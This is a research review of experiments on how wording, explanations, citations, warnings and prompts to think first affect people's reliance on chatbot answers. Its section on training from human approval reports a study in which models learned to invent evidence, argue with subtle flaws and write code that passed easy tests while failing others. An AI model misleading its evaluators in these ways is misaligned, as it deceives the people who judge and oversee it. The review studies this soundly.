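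### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people can tell only a little about an answer's accuracy from the text around it. Its 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer (its internal confidence), which participants did not see.

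The researchers used a score called AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

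Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This finding is less certain, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50–63% right. Even someone who knew how well the models usually performed might have overestimated their accuracy on this test.

A second experiment varied the length of the replies. Depending on the model, long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People were least confident in the bare answers and most confident in the long explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, a measure of this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured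 no difference.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy. That may be right, but the longer explanations also contained more reasoning, and it is sensible to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons one can check. Most of these participants could not check them. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that longer explanations make people more confident without improving their judgement, but it does not show that padding alone would do so.

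### "I'm not sure, but..."

People respond strongly to how certain a reply sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer depending on its opening phrase:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
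| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which is consistent with about 25 judgements per phrase. With that few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for that. The trivia task was simulated and used no real model replies, and people probably had little besides the phrase to judge by.

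Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern with real model answers. People were least confident in the answer when the reply began "I am not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure", and most confident with "sure". The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the judgements in which the two matched. People's estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because they rarely knew a better answer than the one they now doubted.

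In that experiment, the doubtful replies sometimes differed in content as well as wording. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. The doubtful reply suggested that the carts might move off in different directions, which is impossible. A reader might have lost confidence because of the bad physics rather than the words "not completely sure".

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For two of these groups, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The rest of the answer was identical.

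| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without expressed doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt on half of its answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt on half of its answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, compared with the AI that expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt ("it's not clear") changed both in the same direction, but those differences could be due to chance. The two doubt groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't show that first-person wording works better. When answers with and without doubt were compared within each group, impersonal doubt had the clearer effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. First-person doubt lowered it from 79.5%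 to 73.4%, which was not significant.

The researchers attached the doubt at random, so it was as common on right answers as on wrong ones. It gave people no clue about which answers to reject, and helped only because it made them rely less on an AI that was wrong half the time. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues shows the trade-off:

| Share of final answers that were right | AI right, no doubt | AI right, doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, doubt |
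|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

First-person doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same with a better AI, they would cancel out at the AI accuracy p for which 3.0p = 8.4(1 − p), or about 74%. For impersonal doubt, the figure is about 57%. Above these levels, doubt expressed at random would lower people's accuracy overall. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25.

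### Doubt in the right place

If an AI expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong, people could reject its wrong answers and still accept its right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much this would help. In the study's task, a person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI picks a piece to match and places it on a board the person cannot see. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges from this task and said whether they would accept the AI's move. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

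| Message from the AI | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With the description, and doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With the description, and doubt wherever the AI's own estimates were uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |

The original messages were often vague or repeated the person's words, so participants had no way to tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped a good deal, but it added information rather than changing the style. Expressing doubt about wrong moves helped further, but the researchers could target that doubt so accurately only because they knew which moves were wrong.

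In the last row, which is closer to what a real system could do, the doubt depended on how uncertain the AI was when asked to estimate which piece the person meant. Compared with the description alone, this lowered acceptance of wrong moves by only 7 points and of right moves by 18. On these moves, the AI's estimates were no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones, so the AI often expressed doubt about right moves. Participants were judging a recording of someone else's puzzle, and might have asked more questions if they had been solving their own.

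People listen when a chatbot expresses doubt in words, and the harder problem is getting it to do so at the right moments. Other ways of showing uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more.

### Conversational manner

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a more conversational chatbot makes false health information more believable, in an experiment described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The chatbot answered in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got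 the more conversational version found the information more credible.

Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the tendency to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgement. A conversational chatbot seems less like a machine, so people apply this assumption to it less. Sundar adds that a reply to a person's own question seems tailored to it.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the information. They saw a small warning icon, an optional button, a button they had to press, or none of these. Only people who clicked a button trusted the chatbot less. When clicking was optional, the people who clicked may already have been more sceptical.

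The result supports the idea that a chatbot's style affects what people believe. But all participants received false information, so the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style makes people believe false claims in particular or everything the chatbot writes. If it is everything, the same style would also help people accept good medical advice. Participants also rated credibility, which reflects trust, and did not have to choose between ginger and chemotherapy. The investment experiments showed that people's attitudes to an adviser can be a poor guide to whether they follow its advice.

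Jones and colleagues found that discussions with an AI changed many more answers than one-line hints did. But the discussions also contained more arguments and lasted longer, so their conversational tone was only one of several possible causes.

### Warmth

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) came closer to holding the content fixed. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were right. Half of the participants saw a neutral version of the answers. The other half saw a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension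 recorded the sites they visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer (p = .030). This is the result that Yazan and colleagues emphasise, and they suggest that warmth nudges people towards the chatbot without their noticing, especially when they are uncertain. Most of the other results were null:

- When the chatbot was right, warmth had no significant effect on agreement (p = .057).
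- Across all questions, it had no significant effect on agreement (p = .077) or on accuracy.
- When the chatbot was wrong, it did not significantly lower accuracy (p = .347).
- It did not affect whether people questioned the chatbot or checked other sources.

The warm version nearly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot, both when its answers were right and when they were wrong. One estimate fell just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance and the other just outside it, but they are almost the same size, so this is weak evidence that warmth matters more for wrong answers. The more natural reading is that warmth may make people somewhat more likely to agree with any advice, right or wrong.

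People could agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers without becoming less accurate if many of them would otherwise have picked a different wrong option. For example, Ruth is no less accurate when she switches from D to the chatbot's answer, A, because both are wrong.

Another weakness is that the analysis adjusts for how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot and how confident they felt, which they rated after reading its answer. If warmth made the chatbot seem more capable, this adjustment would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The warm version was longer, so length could have contributed to the results. The experiment also compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one, since participants rated the neutral version 4.8 out of 7 for warmth on average and the warm version 5.7.

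How much people checked varied far more from person to person than with the chatbot's warmth. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited sites other than AI tools for every question and 63 never did. Participants who trusted chatbots more checked less.

### The form of the advice

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, varied the whole rhetorical form of the advice. In their study, 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true and said how sure they were. They could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time, and revise their answers. The researchers wrote the advice by hand in eight forms, including a direct statement of the key fact, step-by-step reasoning towards it, and probing questions. Other forms added distracting detail, left out the key fact or mixed in absurdities, such as describing noble gases as generous and high-class.

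Average accuracy rose from 56% before the advice to 72% after it. The gain was about 22 percentage points for step-by-step reasoning, 18 for absurdities and 13 for advice that left out the key fact. Stating the fact directly also clearly improved accuracy, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this or step-by-step reasoning did best. The 10-point gain for distracting detail could be due to chance, and probing questions produced no gain.

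Confidence rose under all eight forms of advice, including the ones that did not make people more accurate. This suggests that almost any advice can make people feel surer, but the study does not isolate the effect of wording. Each form came with its own five claims, so one form may have done better because its claims were easier to correct. Some forms also removed or falsified information. 26 of the 40 claims were false, so a form that made people suspicious of everything would have raised their scores, which could explain why absurd advice seemed to work so well. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the study exploratory.

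Participants most liked the form of advice with distracting detail, which they described as quick and uncomplicated. It had produced no significant gain in accuracy. If people prefer advice that is not the most helpful, training a model on their preferences may lead it to give that kind of advice.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. The developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. This makes the chatbot more accurate if people can recognise correct answers, but it also rewards wrong answers that look right if people approve of them.

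*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes per question, and the 10 programming students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program. Judges earned more for correct decisions.

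For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
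| Wrong answers that judges approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, people judging the trained model did worse than random guessing between each question's two options.

These results show that optimising for approval can make mistakes harder to detect, but they don't show that polished wording was the reason, because the content of the models' answers changed. The trained reading model learned to invent evidence, quote selectively and build arguments with subtle flaws. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' simple tests but failed on other cases. In programming, the reward was success on the two easiest tests, which the researchers used as a stand-in for human approval.

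The judges also had little chance to check the answers, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in the three minutes they had. With unlimited time, the judges would probably have caught more of the mistakes. Both models had only seven billion weights, slightly fewer than Llama-3.1-8b, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current chatbots.

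Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may also explain why models' explanations sound surer than the models' internal confidence warrants, because people tend to prefer long, detailed replies. Their second explanation is that a model writes one word after another, so once it has stated an answer, it may simply continue with text that fits, usually an argument for that answer.

Newer models still seldom express doubt, at least in the puzzle task that Poelitz and colleagues used. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 the same instructions with pictures of the pieces. The models asked for clarification on 3.5%, 16.7% and 6.2% of turns respectively, and hardly ever hedged. But when the researchers asked for the models' estimates separately, the estimates became more uncertain as the instructions became vaguer. This fits the idea that training discourages models from expressing doubt,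 but the experiment did not test the cause.

### Does fluency cause overreliance?

Shaw and Nave suggest that people defer to chatbots because the replies are fluent and confident. This explanation depends on several premises, and some have stronger evidence than others.

There is good evidence that a chatbot's wrong answers read about as well as its right ones, since people who had only the text could barely tell them apart. This does not show that fluency misled them. They did not know the subjects, so they might have done just as badly with clumsy explanations.

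There is good evidence that expressed certainty changes belief when the content stays the same, because Kim and colleagues changed only the opening words. The evidence for warmth and a conversational manner is suggestive, and the effect of length may come from the added reasoning. None of these experiments compared smooth grammar with clumsy grammar, although many people mean smooth grammar when they call a chatbot fluent.

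Wording that changes what people believe may not change how they answer. Expressed doubt changed both, and warmth may have. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence, people became better at judging whether the model's answers were correct, but their own answers were no more accurate.

Finally, even if fluent wording makes people follow a chatbot more, it does not have to make them less accurate. Suppose that it raises the chance of switching by Δ, whether the advice is right or wrong. By the earlier formula for joint accuracy, with u and p again standing for the accuracy of the person and of the advice, this gives

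change in accuracy = Δ(p − u)

In the medical experiment, people were right 74% of the time without the AI, and the AI was right 50% of the time. Under these assumptions, wording that made people switch to the AI's answer 10 percentage points more often would lower their accuracy by about 2.4 points. For someone who is right 55% of the time alone and uses a model that is right 85% of the time, the same wording would raise accuracy by 3 points. In both cases people would accept more wrong answers, so fluent wording can increase overreliance even when it improves their scores.

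Researchers could test the effect of wording directly by first recording people's own answers, then showing them the same right and wrong answers in smooth and clumsy versions. This would show whether smooth wording increases people's acceptance of correct advice as much as their acceptance of wrong advice.

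## What explanations, sources, warnings and checks change

Wording that makes a chatbot sound more confident tends to make people accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, and wording that makes it sound less confident tends to make them accept fewer. Designers want people to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, and have tried explanations, links to sources, warnings, confidence labels and prompts to think first. To judge such a measure, we need to know how it affects both adoption of correct advice (r) and resistance to wrong advice (s). If it raises one and lowers the other, it reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

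Whether the trade is worth making depends on how accurate the chatbot is. By the earlier formula for joint accuracy, a measure that changes r by Δr and s by Δs gives

change in accuracy = p(1 − u)Δr + u(1 − p)Δs

If someone is right 55% of the time alone and uses a model that is right 85% of the time, each percentage point of adoption adds 0.38 points of accuracy. Each point of resistance adds only 0.08, because wrong advice is rare. With a model that is right 60% of the time, the gains are 0.27 and 0.22 points.

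Many of the experiments use an AI that is wrong half the time, which makes caution look more useful than it would be with an accurate chatbot.

### Explanations and links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on four of the eight. The researchers randomly varied whether the reply included an explanation and whether it included three links to sources. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

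| Reply contained | Final answer matched Theta's right answer | Final answer matched Theta's wrong answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the reply, so r and s are unknown, but random assignment means the differences between rows come from what the reply contained.

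Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points. Agreement with right answers rose by six points, but that could be due to chance. Of the measures with data on both right and wrong advice, links are among the few that seem to improve people's judgement rather than just change how readily they agree.

Links alone gave people the highest average accuracy, but only because Theta was wrong so often. Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If those effects held for a more accurate AI, adding an explanation would raise average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

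The links helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one and only 45 did so on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them, but most people who opened a source still gave Theta's wrong answer. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. People chose whether to click, so more careful participants may account for part of the difference. The links were also unusually good because all were real and relevant, and most of the information was accurate. Invented or irrelevant links might only make a wrong answer more convincing.

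Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, Theta answered "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with these self-contradictory replies 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may differ from the rest in other ways that affect agreement.

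An explanation is most useful when checking it is easier than answering the question without it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when this was true. Ruth can check 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 in a few seconds. But if a chatbot explains a historical date by naming a treaty she has never heard of, she would have to look up the treaty, which is no easier than looking up the date.

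### Evidence on the same page

People are much more willing to read evidence when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage and two documents that opened in the same window. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

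The researchers randomly assigned people to see an explanation that gave reasons for the verdict, gave reasons for the AI's uncertainty, or only restated the verdict and percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
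| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but their direction is familiar. People relied slightly more on both right and wrong verdicts when they saw reasons for the verdict, and slightly less on both when they saw reasons for the uncertainty. The study could have missed differences this small.

Warren and colleagues conclude that natural-language explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. Their results fit that conclusion, but everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped. Explanations reduced reading, as 83% of people in the group without them opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them. The outcome is also less strict than a test answer, because someone who declines a correct verdict is only asking for more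 research. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this study as a chapter, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

The AI's certainty percentage had a larger effect. People relied on 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Because the researchers had balanced the claims so that high certainty was as common on wrong verdicts as on right ones, relying more on the high-certainty verdicts did not make people's answers more accurate.

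### When a citation seems to support the answer

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues comes closest to measuring both rates for cited advice. In it, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. CORA is a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and cites passages from them. Before answering again, the physicians judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. They did not see where the passages came from, and a program had highlighted the sentences relevant to the question.

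The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first. It splits them by whether the physician judged that at least one citation supported CORA.

| | Citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive | All |
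|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported the chatbot's advice, their adoption of correct advice was 43 percentage points higher and their resistance to wrong advice was 57 points lower. They gave up right answers for wrong advice 65% of the time, not much less often than they gave up wrong answers for right advice (77%).

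The experiment by Chanda and colleagues cannot establish that perceived support "increased" adoption, as the paper's abstract says, because it did not randomize citations. Every physician saw citations with every answer, and the researchers split the results by the physician's own opinion of them. A doctor who half-remembers that CORA's answer is correct may read the cited passage generously and also switch to that answer. A doctor who is sure of another diagnosis may read the same passage strictly and not switch. The researchers told participants to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer, but people may not manage that. The figures show that physicians followed CORA more often when they thought its citations supported its answer, but not that adding citations would raise adoption from 34% to 77% or lower resistance from 92% to 35%.

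The resistance figures are also imprecise because they are based on 23 and 25 cases. The 95% range for the 34.8% figure is about 17% to 53%.

Chanda and colleagues call it a safety risk that a wrong answer can look well supported. A cited passage may concern the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. The risk is real, but the physicians' reading of the citations did help distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. They saw support for 71% of the correct advice in the table and 48% of the wrong advice. CORA was right in 121 (84%) of the 144 cases where they saw support, so deferring to it in those cases was usually the better choice.

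In the 75 cases without perceived support, CORA was still right twice as often as the physicians. The physicians were sceptical and mostly kept their own answers, which preserved 23 right answers but missed 33 corrections. Across all 736 cases, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it. In a clinic, the right answers lost by copying CORA might matter more than those gained, but test scores can't show whether they would.

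To measure the effect of citations, researchers would have to vary them independently of whether the answer is right. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, and no passages at all. It would also help not to ask some participants to rate the passages, since rating makes them check each one and ordinary users can skip that check.

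### A chatbot or a web search

People can also check an answer by looking it up themselves. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 90 people to use either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The tool answered each query separately and could not hold a conversation. In each of five tasks, participants chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length.

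| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right on the four routine tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right on the task where the tool often erred | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The researchers chose the fifth task because the tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Almost nobody resisted this mistake, and nobody asked again about the oddly small figure. Of the 51 people with the tool, 30 asked a single question. All 23 who got the wrong answer chose the wrong car, and all seven who got the right answer chose the right one.

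Most of those 23 had pasted the task's instructions into the tool. People who asked in their own words tended to get better advice, whereas in *ChatBench* people often lost accuracy by leaving out part of the question. All 11 people who sent four or more queries received correct figures and chose the right car.

The small difference on the routine tasks could be due to chance. If both groups did equally well on those, and one comparison in 20 were as hard for the tool as the fifth one was, its users would lose about two percentage points of accuracy overall and save about half their time. Many people would accept that when choosing between similar cars. They might not accept it if they knew which comparison was the hard one, but participants rated the tool as reliable as the search engine. Some chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, which makes the two tools less different,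 though users may still read only the summary.

### Highlighting doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a visual cue would make people check the answers more carefully. All 120 participants used the same tool, this time built on GPT-3, which gives a probability for each piece of text it writes. One group saw figures in red if their probability was 50% or less. Another saw these in red and the rest in green, and a third saw plain text.

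On the task with the planted difficulty, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the two routine tasks was about the same in all three groups. So the colours helped people catch wrong advice without making them less likely to follow correct advice.

The highlights worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people whose first query on the difficult task asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 who saw highlighted text asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 who saw plain text. On the preceding task, where the answer was right, 5 of 24 in the highlighted-text groups did so.

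The test conditions favoured the highlighting. The researchers had supplied the tool with the true measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult task, so red marked mistakes with unusual accuracy and a second query would return the correct measurements. If a model were confidently wrong, its mistakes would appear in plain text or, worse, in green. *When Should I Trust This?* cites another experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of a reply reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct replies.

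### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

General warnings are easier to give than any of this, because nobody has to work out which answers are doubtful. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one in a randomized trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three written cases, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

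Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds of changing were 1.09 times as high with the warning, but the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could still have had a sizeable effect in either direction.

Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the warning had little room to change the students' answers because they already gave ChatGPT so little weight. Someone who keeps their own answer 85% of the time can hardly become much more cautious. The same warning might have more effect on people who follow nearly everything a chatbot writes, or they might be so used to it that they no longer notice it.

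The trial also could not measure either rate, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Even if the warning had halved the number of changes, that would not have shown whether the students had become better at judging advice. The title's claim that warnings "fail" is therefore too broad. The trial found no sign that this warning changed how often these students took advice.

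*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies to understand chatbots that speak for an organization, such as an airline's or a hospital's service assistant. The review found little research on these chatbots, so most of its evidence comes from search tools, quizzes and simulated advice. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where an AI tends to fail looked more promising. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, for example, such descriptions improved people's reliance on an AI in three kinds of task.

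That difference makes sense given the two rates. The warning "It can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so at best it makes people rely less on all of them. People who are warned that "It often confuses cargo space with the seats up and the seats down" know which answer to check.

A warning may not protect the organization much either. In a case the review describes, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

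Chatbot errors can still mislead people who have had longer training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free suggestions. Because all of the physicians had taken the course, the trial does not show whether they would have done worse without it.

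### Changes in trust and changes in answers

Some studies of these measures record only what people think of a chatbot. For example, *When Should I Trust This?* describes an experiment from June 2025 in which 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one exchange about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The reply was right or wrong and came with a confidence label, a percentage, a bubble, source icons alone, source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed, or nothing.

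The type of indicator slightly affected how much participants trusted the replies. They rated the accuracy of replies with signs of high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for replies with signs of low confidence. These signs appeared on both right and wrong replies, so they didn't help people tell them apart. Once participants learned whether the reply was right, the differences in trust between types of indicator disappeared. Trust rose by about half a point after a right reply and fell by 1.4 points after a wrong one.

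Participants were not asked to answer the question themselves, so the experiment did not directly measure whether they would adopt or resist the chatbot's advice. A shift of 0.15 on a rating scale could accompany a large change in behaviour or none.

The highlighting experiment shows that people's behaviour can change a lot while their ratings of a tool barely change. Colours at least doubled accuracy on the difficult task, but people rated the tool's reliability about the same with them (3.8 and 4.0 out of 5) as without (4.1). Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment that found the opposite, in which information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims it had generated.

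Blanchard and colleagues distinguish reliance from two earlier steps: scepticism, which is recognizing that a reply may need checking, and verification, which is checking it. Someone may doubt an answer but not check it, or check it against a page that repeats the mistake. All 18 studies in the review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When a measure such as a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people never became suspicious or became suspicious but didn't check.

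People's own accounts don't reliably show how often they check a chatbot's answers. In a survey of 1,000 American users reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, about 95% said they verify chatbot replies at least some of the time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 61% never opened a link, even though the links were right under the answer. The survey respondents may have been thinking of more important questions, and the experiment offered no reward for being right.

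People may also misinterpret confidence labels. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage to mean the chance that the reply was right, while others took it to mean the share of the reply that was accurate or that came from its source. The labels are meant to guide checking, but one user assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

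### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that interrupt people before they can accept an answer. With AI advice, such a measure might delay the AI's suggestion or require people to commit to their own answer before seeing it. Medicine and aviation used these measures first, in the form of checklists and pauses in which a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues brought the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on decisions about nutrition.

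These interruptions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but the versions that helped people most were also the ones they liked least. The benefits were largest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help less.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed to reduce the AI's biasing influence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Requiring people to answer first is also a forcing measure, and it made little difference to final accuracy in *ChatBench*. The dermatologists all answered first, yet they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers that CORA contradicted.

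Committing to an answer may not be enough, because it gives people something to compare with the advice but does not show them which is wrong. It may also make them cling to a wrong answer, which would raise resistance and lower adoption.

A newer approach is to ask a question about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied long writing tasks, such as summarizing product reviews, in which an AI first showed a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step. The 214 participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered whatever prompt their group had, and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned four conditions:

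- One group picked a step in the plan and named an assumption the AI had made in choosing it.
- Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third did both.
- A control group just clicked "Proceed".

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to the mental effort people reported. Using both prompts was no better. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that looking for hidden assumptions suits reviewing a plan better than imagining alternatives does. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, however, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would pick the less effective one.

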